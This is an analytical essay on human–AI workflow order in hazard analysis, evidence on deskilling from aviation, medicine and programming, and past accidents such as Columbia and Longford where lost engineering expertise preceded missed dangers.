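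Some developers in the code-review experiment received a review that contained every planted issue, and they believed an AI had written it. They usually ended up with all of the issues, but they saved no time compared with developers who received no review, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a study of 4,335 code changes at a company that used automated review, where the average time to close a change went up. A manager who cuts the review schedule because the draft arrived quickly may be wrong to expect reviewers to finish sooner.

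### Human-first and independent work on the same schedule

Siddique's best result, 90%, comes from having the engineer do the analysis first. The engineer finds 85% alone. The tool then searches for the other 15%, but seeing the engineer's list reduces its ability by 30%, and the engineer accepts 70% of its valid suggestions. The total is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.898.

Siddique's definition of human-first work includes time pressure, but this calculation leaves it out. He suggests 85% of the hours as typical for independent analysis. At that level, the engineer's share falls to 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, and the total becomes 0.7225 + 0.2775 × 0.3185 = 0.81, where 0.3185 is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65. That is below the 85% an unhurried engineer finds without any tool. To match that 85%, the engineer has to keep about 92% of the original hours, or 37 out of 40.

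His 88% figure for independent analysis assumes three engineers, while the examples of tool-first and human-first work assume one. The formula for k engineers is 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × (1 − H)^k × (1 − T), where 0.12 is the shared blind spot. With one engineer, the formula gives 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.84, just under the baseline of 0.85.

That result can't be right, because the merged list contains everything the engineer found alone. The formula subtracts the blind spot from the merged list but not from the baseline. Siddique's values imply that misses are correlated for 30% of hazards and that everyone misses 40% of those. On that reading, an engineer alone would find at most 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 78%, and an independent tool would add at least six points.

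The formulas for tool-first and human-first work also leave out blind spots, so the ranking of 90% above 88% means very little. Each workflow in the table uses one engineer, the 65% tool and the same number of hours.

| Workflow | 40 hours | 34 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer without the tool | 85% | 72% | 51% |
| Tool-first | 70% | 69% | 68% |
| Human-first | 90% | 81% | 67% |
| Independent, no shared blind spot | 95% | 90% | 83% |
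| Independent, with the 12% blind spot | 84% | 81% | 76% |

With 40 hours, the same engineer and tool find 20 points more in human-first work than in tool-first review. With 24 hours, this advantage disappears. Independent work does best when no formula includes a blind spot, but largely because Siddique assumes that the lead analyst keeps every valid finding from both lists. A lead analyst could be just as sceptical of the tool's suggestions as the engineer is in human-first work, and merging the lists also takes time.

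The 24-hour column also depends on the assumption that detection falls in proportion to the hours. Engineers probably find the obvious hazards first, so the last hours of an analysis should uncover fewer hazards than the first. If every hour instead uncovers the same share of the remaining hazards, an engineer who finds 85% in 40 hours would find 68% in 24. Human-first work would then reach 78%, compared with 71% for tool-first review.

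The answer changes if the tool is strong enough. If it finds 90% of hazards, tool-first review finds 91% even in 24 hours, while human-first work finds 73% in the same time. With the full 40 hours, the two approaches find practically the same share. A company with such a tool would lose nothing by starting from its draft, but it would need evidence that the tool finds 90%, and no such evidence exists for any hazard-analysis tool.

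### Experiments on the order of work

The experiments that directly compare the two orders come from medicine, and the differences they found are smaller than in Siddique's example. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who could use the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first and then saw its opinion scored 82%, up from 75% for their first answers. The three-point difference between the groups was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But the group that started with the AI did significantly better, by about nine points, on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient.

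The AI scored 87% on these cases by itself, better than the doctors, so this result isn't strong evidence against the competence shadow. With 75% for the doctor, 87% for the tool and no time pressure, Siddique's formulas predict 89% for tool-first work and 86% for human-first work. The predicted gap is right, but both scores are three or four points too high, perhaps because real doctors sometimes reject correct advice even when they see it first. The match may be luck, since diagnosis scores aren't detection rates. Still, the trial fits the idea that the order does little harm when the tool is better than the person.

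Everett and colleagues also found that the AI copied the doctors, even though they had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of cases, the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had those answers, and 3% of the time when it worked without them. A tool that repeats the hazards the engineer has already listed is a poor way to find the missing ones. Engineers can easily avoid this by giving the tool the system description without their own list, then comparing the two lists afterwards.

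*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays of dogs with an AI image-recognition tool. Eleven saw the AI's findings immediately, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged something, the first group agreed 71% of the time and the second 65%. For findings on which experts rarely disagree, the first group was less accurate than the second when the AI was wrong (62% against 66%) but more accurate when it was right (96% against 94%).

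These effects nearly cancelled out. Radiologists who saw the AI's result first were 91% accurate overall and missed 16% of the findings, while those who recorded a diagnosis first were 90% accurate and missed 17%. Recording a diagnosis first didn't take noticeably longer. For findings that needed urgent care, the order barely changed how often the radiologists agreed with the AI, possibly because they looked more carefully at those anyway. The study was too small to rule out modest differences in accuracy.

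Its least favorable result for human-first work is that radiologists who had already committed to a diagnosis revised it in only 5% of the cases where they and the AI disagreed. The AI was often wrong in those cases, so this doesn't mean they rejected 95% of its good advice. But if engineers accepted only 5% of a tool's valid suggestions, human-first work in Siddique's example would find 85%, the same as working without the tool. The dermatology doctors discussed earlier, who also answered first, adopted correct advice 64% of the time when they needed it, close to his assumed 70%.

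Researchers have studied teams less than individuals. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops in which 54 people listed the possible benefits and harms of an AI product. AI help improved the results for a chatbot companion but not for a system that allocates donor kidneys, which requires more specialised knowledge. Teams used the AI less when collecting first ideas than when sorting them and planning what to do. Govers and colleagues recommend that early on the AI give hints rather than solutions, and only when a team is stuck. They didn't compare teams that used the AI first with teams that used it second, but the kidney result suggests caution in safety engineering, where most of the work is specialised.

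There is also an argument for letting the tool start. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* suggests that a language model can get around the confirmation bias that makes engineers miss failures. An engineer who starts with an empty page still remembers the last product's hazard list, which can narrow the search just as a tool's draft can. This supports having two different starting points more than any particular order.

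Some workflows don't fit either order. In the most productive one in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, experts and ChatGPT took turns, so neither finished an analysis before the other began. Tetteh and colleagues keep the tool-first order but instruct the model to stop after each stage, prompt the engineer for additions and removals, and list areas where it may have missed hazards. These steps take almost no extra effort, and they might shift some of the engineer's attention from checking the output to looking for what is missing. However, the model can't list an area that it has no information about.

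### How to measure the shadow

Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers analyze hazards under each workflow. In the trial suggested earlier, one group would work from an AI draft with known hazards deleted, and a second group would work without a draft. This would measure s directly, as the share of the deleted hazards that engineers find with the draft divided by the share they find without it. The researchers would need a system whose hazards are unusually well known, for example from several separate expert analyses and years of accident reports. Using the same hazards for both groups avoids the problem in the code-review estimate, where the tool may have missed the issues that were hardest to find.

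A few more measurements would help separate the mechanisms. Screen recordings would show how much time engineers spend checking the list and how much they spend searching beyond it. Researchers could measure lost confidence by asking engineers to keep private notes, which would show the hazards they thought of but left out. To measure scope framing, researchers should delete some hazards from categories the draft still covers and others from categories it leaves out altogether. Randomly assigning different time limits would show whether detection falls in proportion to the time available.

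Two studies of software security offer useful designs. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), programmers repair vulnerable code. Each participant solves two problems alone and two with a language model, and each problem is solved alone by some participants and with the model by others. This prevents a few very skilled participants or one easy problem from deciding the result. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) gives participants five real and five bogus threats for each system and asks which are realistic. A human-first trial could mix bogus suggestions into the tool's list in the same way, so that an engineer who accepts everything doesn't appear to have good judgment. Researchers can measure how far the tool copies the engineer without extra participants by running it with and without the engineer's list.

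Such a trial wouldn't need to be very large. If detection rates vary between engineers with a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a guess, 16 engineers per workflow would give an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point loss that Siddique's values imply for tool-first review with full hours. Four workflows would need 64 engineers, slightly fewer than the number of doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Detecting the five-point gain he calculates for human-first work would take about 140 engineers per workflow.

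## Do engineers lose skill, or never gain it, when a tool does the work?

Siddique assumes in the calculations that an engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards. But an engineer who spends years reviewing a tool's drafts may get worse at searching for hazards, and a new graduate who has only reviewed drafts may never reach that rate.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators of automated plants and aircraft can lose skill. Designers automate a plant because they think operators are unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate and expect them to take over when something goes wrong. Operators then need more skill than usual because the plant is behaving oddly, but the computer has been doing the routine work that used to keep them in practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need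 anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

Bainbridge argues that experts can lose a skill by not using it, so that an operator who once adjusted a process smoothly now overshoots. Beginners may never acquire the skill, because knowledge of how a plant behaves comes only from operating it and seeing what happens. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. Even a skilled operator may not know what the plant is currently doing, so manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out.

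If a tool does the hazard analysis for an emergency brake, an engineer working on the brake could likewise forget how to search for hazards, never learn how, or know too little about this brake. Bainbridge argued from earlier research and had no new data. Later studies have tested parts of her argument, mostly in aviation, medicine and programming.

### Experts who stop practising

In 2014 Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigation step, and recognising instrument failures.

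Bainbridge had expected hand control to deteriorate, particularly its fine timing, but the pilots did better than that. This offers little reassurance for safety engineers, because hazard analysis is entirely mental work. The study was small and had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown by hand. Nobody had measured the same pilots years earlier, so some of them may never have been good at the tasks they found hard.

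The pilots' performance on the thinking tasks was also related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying. Perhaps people can keep a mental skill by closely following what the automation does, without doing the task themselves. An engineer reviewing a draft might stay in practice by working through the brake's behaviour, but not by skimming.

The most widely reported study of experts is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

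Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres before and after they introduced such a tool, looking only at examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or nearly twice as large as the estimate. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him, and suggested that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

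The design does not rule out other explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients. The last is a particular problem here because, once the tool was available, the centres could use it for some patients and not for others. If patients with a higher risk of adenomas were more likely to get the AI examination, the detection rate among the rest would fall even if no doctor had lost any skill. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found lower odds of detection, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

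Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. If the drop is real, they may instead have got used to searching less carefully because they expected the tool to point things out. A missed adenoma harms the patient either way, but a careless habit is probably easier to reverse than a lost skill.

Other evidence points in the opposite direction. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a medical journal editorial, describes research by Okumura and colleagues on AI-assisted colonoscopy as a reassuring signal. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study. That study, the Polish one, is a good reason to measure unassisted performance elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that AI makes experts worse.

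The Polish detection rate fell by about a fifth. If an engineer's ability to find hazards fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 85% to 67%. In Siddique's example, with the full 40 hours, human-first work would then find 77% of hazards instead of 90%. Tool-first review would find 69% instead of 70%, because the reviewer finds so few of the hazards that the tool missed. A company whose engineers routinely review the tool's drafts could therefore lose much of their skill with almost no effect on its current results. The loss would affect results when the tool failed or when the company tried to return to human-first work. The Polish figure only illustrates the mechanism, since nobody knows how fast hazard-analysis skill decays.

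### Beginners who start with the tool

The clearest evidence on beginners comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

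The AI group scored about 50% on the quiz, compared with 65 to 67% for the others. Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, describes the difference as 17%, but the difference in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, which could easily be due to chance. However, four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

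The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code and why. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score. A plausible explanation is that AI prevented mistakes that participants would otherwise have practised finding and fixing. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical participant with AI ran into one.

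How people used the assistant was also related to how much they learned. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 24% |
| Began with questions, then delegated all the code | 4 | 35% |
| Delegated all the code from the start | 4 | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
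| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, while the 12 in the top three averaged 33%. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and the curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have learned more anyway. The result therefore doesn't show that a company only has to teach juniors to ask for explanations.

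The trial measured about an hour's work, and the quiz followed immediately. The participants' jobs did not depend on knowing Trio. A programmer who has to work with the library for a year might catch up, or might delegate everything and fall further behind.

Experiments in other fields produced both losses and gains. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews trials that tested people without AI after they had used it:

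| Participants | What the AI did | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 school pupils learning maths | Gave answers freely | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Pupils in the same maths trial | Gave hints instead of solutions | No detectable loss |
| 1,222 people in several trials | Assisted with tasks | Worse, mostly among those who asked for solutions |
| 120 learners | Unrestricted chatbot | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
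| 211 people | Assistant they could use as they liked | Better by 0.27 standard deviations |
| 968 people practising empathetic communication | Judged and guided their attempts | Better by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures |

The maths trial is the most useful for tool designers because it compared two versions of the same model. Pupils using the plain version solved 48% more practice problems than the control group, and those using the version that gave hints solved 127% more. The pupils given hints didn't do significantly worse in the exam, so in this case they didn't have to give up later skill to do better work with the tool.

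A hazard-analysis tool could work in a similar way. For the emergency brake, it could ask the junior engineer what happens if the radar loses a stored setting, wait for an answer, and then point out what the answer overlooked. This would take longer than giving the engineer a list of ten hazards, which makes it less attractive to a company that bought the tool to save hours.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise for contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use, such as solving more problems on the first attempt, were associated with smaller skill gains among users who seemed to be replacing practice with AI, but not among those who seemed to be using it alongside practice. The study couldn't observe AI use directly, and weaker or less motivated programmers may be more likely to let a tool do the work.

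Fan concludes that the trials are too small and too specific to show whether AI is eroding skills across society. There is even less evidence for safety engineering, where nobody seems to have tested whether people learn hazard analysis better or worse with a generative tool. AI researchers have also shown little interest in deskilling. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on it.

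### Knowing this particular system

Engineers also learn about the product by working on it. The programmer who wrote the brake's filter for false detections probably remembers why it ignores objects below a certain size. When another team proposes a new camera, that programmer may realise that the old size limit no longer works. An equally skilled engineer who only approved the filter is less likely to notice this.

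*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of knowledge with 54 computer-science students who built a small web game. About half had an AI agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on questions about what their own code contained and how it worked.

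The students then had to add features using only the limited chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, because they started with better code. After the researchers accounted for the quality of the starting code, the former agent users did worse. So the agent improved the students' code but left them understanding it less well, and in this small project the two effects roughly cancelled out. They might not cancel out in a brake controller that a team modifies for ten years, because each change depends on somebody understanding the earlier ones.

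Among the students who used the agent, beginners submitted code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood their own code less well. A manager who judges junior staff by their output would have trouble telling the beginners from the more skilled.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a simpler test. Immediately after programming, 22 of the 26 students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 14 of the 29 who had used ChatGPT. In a later test, 12 of the 29 couldn't recall any line, compared with one of the 26. Engineers can look up a line they've forgotten, but people usually look something up only when they suspect it matters. An engineer who doesn't remember the size limit in the filter has no reason to think of it when the camera changes.

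Rob Alexander, a safety researcher at the University of York, thinks the main purpose of safety analysis is understanding. He argues in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (2026) that hazard analysis, safety cases and similar activities are valuable because engineers discover things they didn't know before. The hazard lists and fault trees are by-products, and some of their contents, such as the overall probability at the top of a fault tree, are often highly questionable. How much engineers learn depends on how they did the work, and nobody can judge it from the document alone. Alexander allows that generative tools may help, but advises great caution.

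If he is right, a tool could write a perfect hazard table and the engineers would still miss what they learn by working it out together. During a HAZOP meeting, a brake engineer and a sensor engineer may discover that each had assumed the other's part would reject shadows. The table records the hazard in one line, but the engineers also learn where their assumptions differ, and they may use that knowledge months later in a design decision that no hazard table covers. If a tool writes the line, the engineers may approve it without having that conversation.

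Plants made operators write down instrument readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Still, Alexander probably undervalues the document. Designers who weren't at the meeting get their requirements from the table, and it stays on file after the people who understood the brake have retired. A correct table from a tool may protect drivers better than an incomplete one from a team that learned a lot by writing it. His argument is strongest when the people who do the analysis go on to design, test and modify the system, and weakest when an outside consultant writes it and never sees the product again.

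A safety assessor could also test the team's understanding separately from the document, much as Balepur and colleagues did by asking students about their own code. The assessor might ask the team, without the table in front of them, what the brake does if the camera and radar disagree, or which hazard they would reconsider if the car could tow a trailer. Poor answers would show that the people responsible for the table don't understand the system it describes, though good answers wouldn't prove that the table is complete.

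### Who will succeed today's experts?

Companies used to give new engineers simpler work, such as filling in routine rows of an FMEA. A generative tool can now draft those rows, so a company may decide it needs fewer new engineers. Fan cites economic models in which automating entry-level tasks removes the way juniors pick up unwritten knowledge.

Some US data fit this account. Using payroll records, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, although they found no widespread displacement of workers. In a 2025 study of about 285,000 US firms, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI relative to other firms, mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more.

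Several other things could have reduced junior hiring at the same time. US interest rates rose sharply from 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. A 2022 tax change also raised the cost of software development for US companies by making them spread the deduction over several years. The Stanford study tries to account for such explanations by comparing jobs within the same firm. That rules out a firm-wide hiring freeze as the cause, but not cuts aimed at software teams, where many jobs are exposed to AI. Firms that adopt AI early may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

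AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, but neither study shows how much or looks at safety engineers separately. A carmaker that has to satisfy a regulator may behave quite differently from a web company. Even so, a modest fall in hiring can have a large effect later. Suppose an industry has 30 senior specialists in brake safety. Each year two retire, and two engineers who joined ten years earlier take their places. If the industry hires no juniors for five years, it still has 30 specialists a decade after the freeze began. Over the next five years, nobody is ready to replace the ten who retire, and the number falls to 20. Doubling junior hiring once the shortage becomes visible would take another ten years to help.

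A single company can recruit experts from its competitors or suppliers, as Ford partly did to replace the knowledge of veterans who had left, but the industry as a whole can't. Each company has a reason to let others pay for training, because a junior who takes ten years to become an expert may then leave. This problem is older than AI, but it gets worse when a tool makes a junior's first few years of work less useful to the employer.

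Juniors who do get hired may also learn less from their colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) describes interviews with junior software developers, most of whom felt they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. In 12 of the 13 interviews, developers said they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use. They still asked about business rules, project conventions and the overall design.

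That could be an improvement, since seniors spend less time on questions a tool can answer and more on those that require experience. But a simple question can expose a larger misunderstanding. A junior who asks a senior how to read the radar's position setting may also learn why the default value is dangerous, which the junior wouldn't have known to ask. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software engineers, suggests that engineers also review other people's code less when they work with AI. Many programmers see mistakes they haven't made themselves through such reviews.

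*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) calls the combination of fewer junior posts and poorer learning a "skill pipeline problem". It argues that juniors can't skip programming and just learn to write precise specifications for AI tools, because writing a good specification requires a deep understanding of code. This is an argument, not a finding, but it applies fairly well to hazard analysis, where an engineer needs some idea of how brakes fail to tell a tool what to look for.

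### Calculators, simulation and skills that nobody needs any more

People had similar worries about earlier tools, and they were often wrong. In 1986 Hembree and Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in schools. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine or ten, when sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils, possibly because children that age are still learning the arithmetic the calculator does for them. If so, the studies better support giving a tool to engineers who have learned the basics than to beginners.

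Engineers stopped doing much of their hand calculation when simulation software arrived, and few would want to go back. The software lets them examine far more designs, and structures are probably safer for it. They also lost some skills they don't miss. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, observe that JavaScript programmers don't need to understand assembly language, the low-level instructions underneath, and that assembly programmers don't need to understand semiconductor physics.

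Hasan and colleagues add that such layers sometimes leak, meaning that a problem in a lower layer causes a failure that only someone who understands that layer can explain. In 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian offshore platform, sank during a test because its designers' simulation had underestimated the shear stress in one part of the structure by almost half. An engineer who could roughly estimate that stress by hand might have noticed the error. After the accident, the industry could keep using simulation, but it needed people who could tell when a result was implausible.

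A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so its users have little need for the skill to check it, whereas generative tools for hazard analysis still make many mistakes. Fan also points out that earlier technologies took over simpler mental work, and schools responded by teaching the harder kind. In a large set of student conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, students most often handed over creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%), which are near the top of the usual scale of difficulty. It is less clear what schools should teach when a tool can do some of the harder work too.

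People can also learn from AI tools, sometimes because the tools let them attempt work they otherwise couldn't. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reports a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 37% of whom described doing work they previously couldn't do. Some of them had learned new skills in the process. These are the developers' own impressions, and people who can do more with a tool may overestimate what they could do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants scored higher on logic puzzles with AI help than they did after it was removed.

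Colonoscopy provides a more direct test. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with an AI detection tool with doctors who had trained conventionally. The AI-trained doctors performed better in their later independent work. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so individual talent could explain the difference. Still, a beginner could plausibly learn to recognise adenomas faster when a tool keeps pointing them out, just as a junior engineer might learn from a tool that keeps raising hazards they hadn't thought of.

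Most engineers will probably stop needing some skills, such as formatting an FMEA table, just as most programmers stopped needing to write assembly language. Engineers will still need to be able to think of missing hazards, because they can't otherwise check whether the tool has missed one.

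## Have earlier cuts in engineering expertise led to missed dangers?

No published inquiry seems to have traced an accident to engineers losing skills because of a generative AI tool. But organisations were moving, cutting and outsourcing engineers long before such tools existed, and inquiries examined some of the accidents that followed. Three relevant cases are the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, an explosion at an Australian gas plant, and a fire aboard a British military aircraft. In each case investigators found that expertise had been lost and that people had missed a danger, but it is much harder to show that one caused the other.

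### Columbia and the Crater model

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the foam made a hole in the wing's leading edge, which let in superheated air during re-entry. Engineers noticed the strike on film the day after launch, so they had about two weeks to assess the damage.

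Boeing, which did much of this analysis for NASA, had moved its shuttle engineering from Huntington Beach in California to Houston in 2001. About 80% of the 500 engineers refused to go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Brain Drain Linked to Shuttle Disaster*, so Boeing had to hire and train replacements in Texas. The article doesn't suggest that Boeing moved the work to save money. Steve Oswald, Boeing's shuttle programme manager, said being closer to NASA's Johnson Space Center had improved communication and the move had produced a stronger team.

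The Houston office also took over Crater, a computer model that estimates how deeply debris will penetrate the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. Engineers had adapted it between 1979 and 1985 from a 1966 equation for the damage that tiny meteoroids might do to Apollo spacecraft. The formula is:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × τ^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole, and L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the part of the debris's speed directed straight into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and τ are the tile's strength and density. For pieces of the same shape, density and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter. The constant 0.0195 is empirical, so the formula is reliable only for the kind of debris that engineers had tested.

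| Quantity | Range for which Crater was valid | Columbia's foam, as analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The foam was 400 times larger than the largest test piece. Nobody had tested bigger pieces because nobody believed they could hit the shuttle. But the foam's speed, density and proportions were all within the limits, so somebody who checked only those would have found nothing wrong. The board noted that people used the Crater model on an event it wasn't designed for because it produces results quickly. More general simulation codes existed, but Boeing and NASA hadn't approved them, because checking them against test data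 would have taken time.

The move weakened the check provided by expert judgement about what Crater's output meant. The engineer who ran the model had formal training and Boeing's certification, but he had used it only twice before. He had reservations about applying it to such a large piece of foam, yet he didn't consult the engineers in Huntington Beach who had previously performed or overseen Crater analyses. This was the first mission on which those engineers weren't directly involved.

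Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile itself, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The team discounted this prediction for two reasons. In tests with small debris, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the debris made, so engineers considered it "conservative". The formula also does not account for a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were correct, but the board found that the team had no theoretical or experimental basis for assuming that such a large piece of debris would stop at that layer.

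The fatal damage was to the wing's leading edge, which is made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. The team assessed it with a similar formula, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 by firing small pieces of ice. The formula predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and in one of the team's scenarios the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers concluded that the leading edge would survive. Some of them were uncomfortable with this conclusion, but nobody analyzed it further. After the accident, investigators fired a block of foam at a replica of the leading edge and blew a large hole in it.

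The software had therefore indicated possible penetration in both places, and people discounted the results. This is nearly the opposite of automation bias, in which people follow a tool's output blindly. The engineers relied on a rule about the tool ("it exaggerates") without knowing how far it applied. More experienced users might have known, although even they had no test data for debris of this size.

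The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed the analyst's inexperience and the absence of the Huntington Beach experts among its findings. It didn't say that the foam assessment would have been correct without the move. It thought the Houston team's training was adequate, but found that the team didn't yet understand the theory behind Crater as well as a more senior group. It attributed the uncertainty in the damage assessment to management failures, poor communication, inadequate images, misuse of tools and flawed engineering judgement.

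Engineers in Huntington Beach told investigators that they would have reached a different conclusion. Oswald disputed this in the Los Angeles Times, and pointed out that by their own account they would have been wrong about the leading edge too. They would have warned NASA about the tiles, which was the wrong reason to worry about the foam. That warning might still have persuaded NASA to inspect the wing, which NASA later judged astronauts could easily have done on a spacewalk, though repairing the hole in orbit would have been very risky. A source close to the board told the newspaper that "we might never know" whether the lost engineers would have made the difference.

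There is also good reason to doubt that better analysis would have been enough. When the engineers briefed a manager, they told him about large uncertainties, including the use of Crater on such a big piece of debris. An hour later he summarised their work at a meeting of senior managers, who asked no technical questions. NASA had also turned down engineers' requests for images of the wing in orbit.

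The evidence about cost cutting is more direct for the launch cameras. One of the cameras that should have filmed the foam strike was out of focus because its lens was badly maintained. The board wrote, in a passage that Spaceflight Now reproduces, that cuts to the budget and camera staff appeared to have weakened NASA's ability to track launches. Clearer film might have shown the engineers where the foam hit, which they badly needed to know.

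### Longford and the missing HAZOP

On 25 September 1998 a steel vessel burst at a gas plant run by Exxon's subsidiary Esso in Longford, Victoria, Australia. The escaping gas ignited, killing two workers and injuring eight. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* estimates that the accident affected 1.4 million households. Many people had no gas for 19 days.

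Esso had moved the plant's engineers to Melbourne, about two hours' drive away, in 1992. Management wanted them to serve more facilities "more efficiently", according to Understanding Society's *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), a blog post on sociologist Andrew Hopkins's accident research. The engineers could still visit the plant, take phone calls from operators and follow the plant's readings remotely through a data system. But the system recorded only about 30% of the instruments in the part of the plant that failed, according to the Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*.

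The move weakened a mostly informal check. Engineers on site had watched whether the plant was running within safe limits, and operators had learned from talking to them. The Royal Commission that investigated the accident found that their absence "deprived operations personnel of engineering expertise and knowledge", and that phone calls and visits didn't make up for it. This is plausible, because an operator who doesn't know that very cold steel is dangerous has no reason to phone an engineer about it.

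Esso also never did a formal hazard and operability (HAZOP) study of Gas Plant 1, the oldest of its three gas plants at Longford and the one that exploded. It had studied the other two in 1994. It planned the Gas Plant 1 study for 1995 and included the cost in successive budgets until 1998. The Royal Commission heard no satisfactory explanation of why the study didn't happen.

Everyone missed the hazard that began when pumps stopped circulating hot oil. Cold liquid kept flowing through one of the vessels the oil had heated, cooling it from its normal temperature of around 100°C to about −48°C and making its steel brittle. Workers trying to fix a leak in a neighbouring vessel decided to warm that vessel by restarting the flow of oil. Nearly four hours after the pumps had stopped, hot oil entered the brittle vessel, one part of it expanded faster than another, and a weld cracked.

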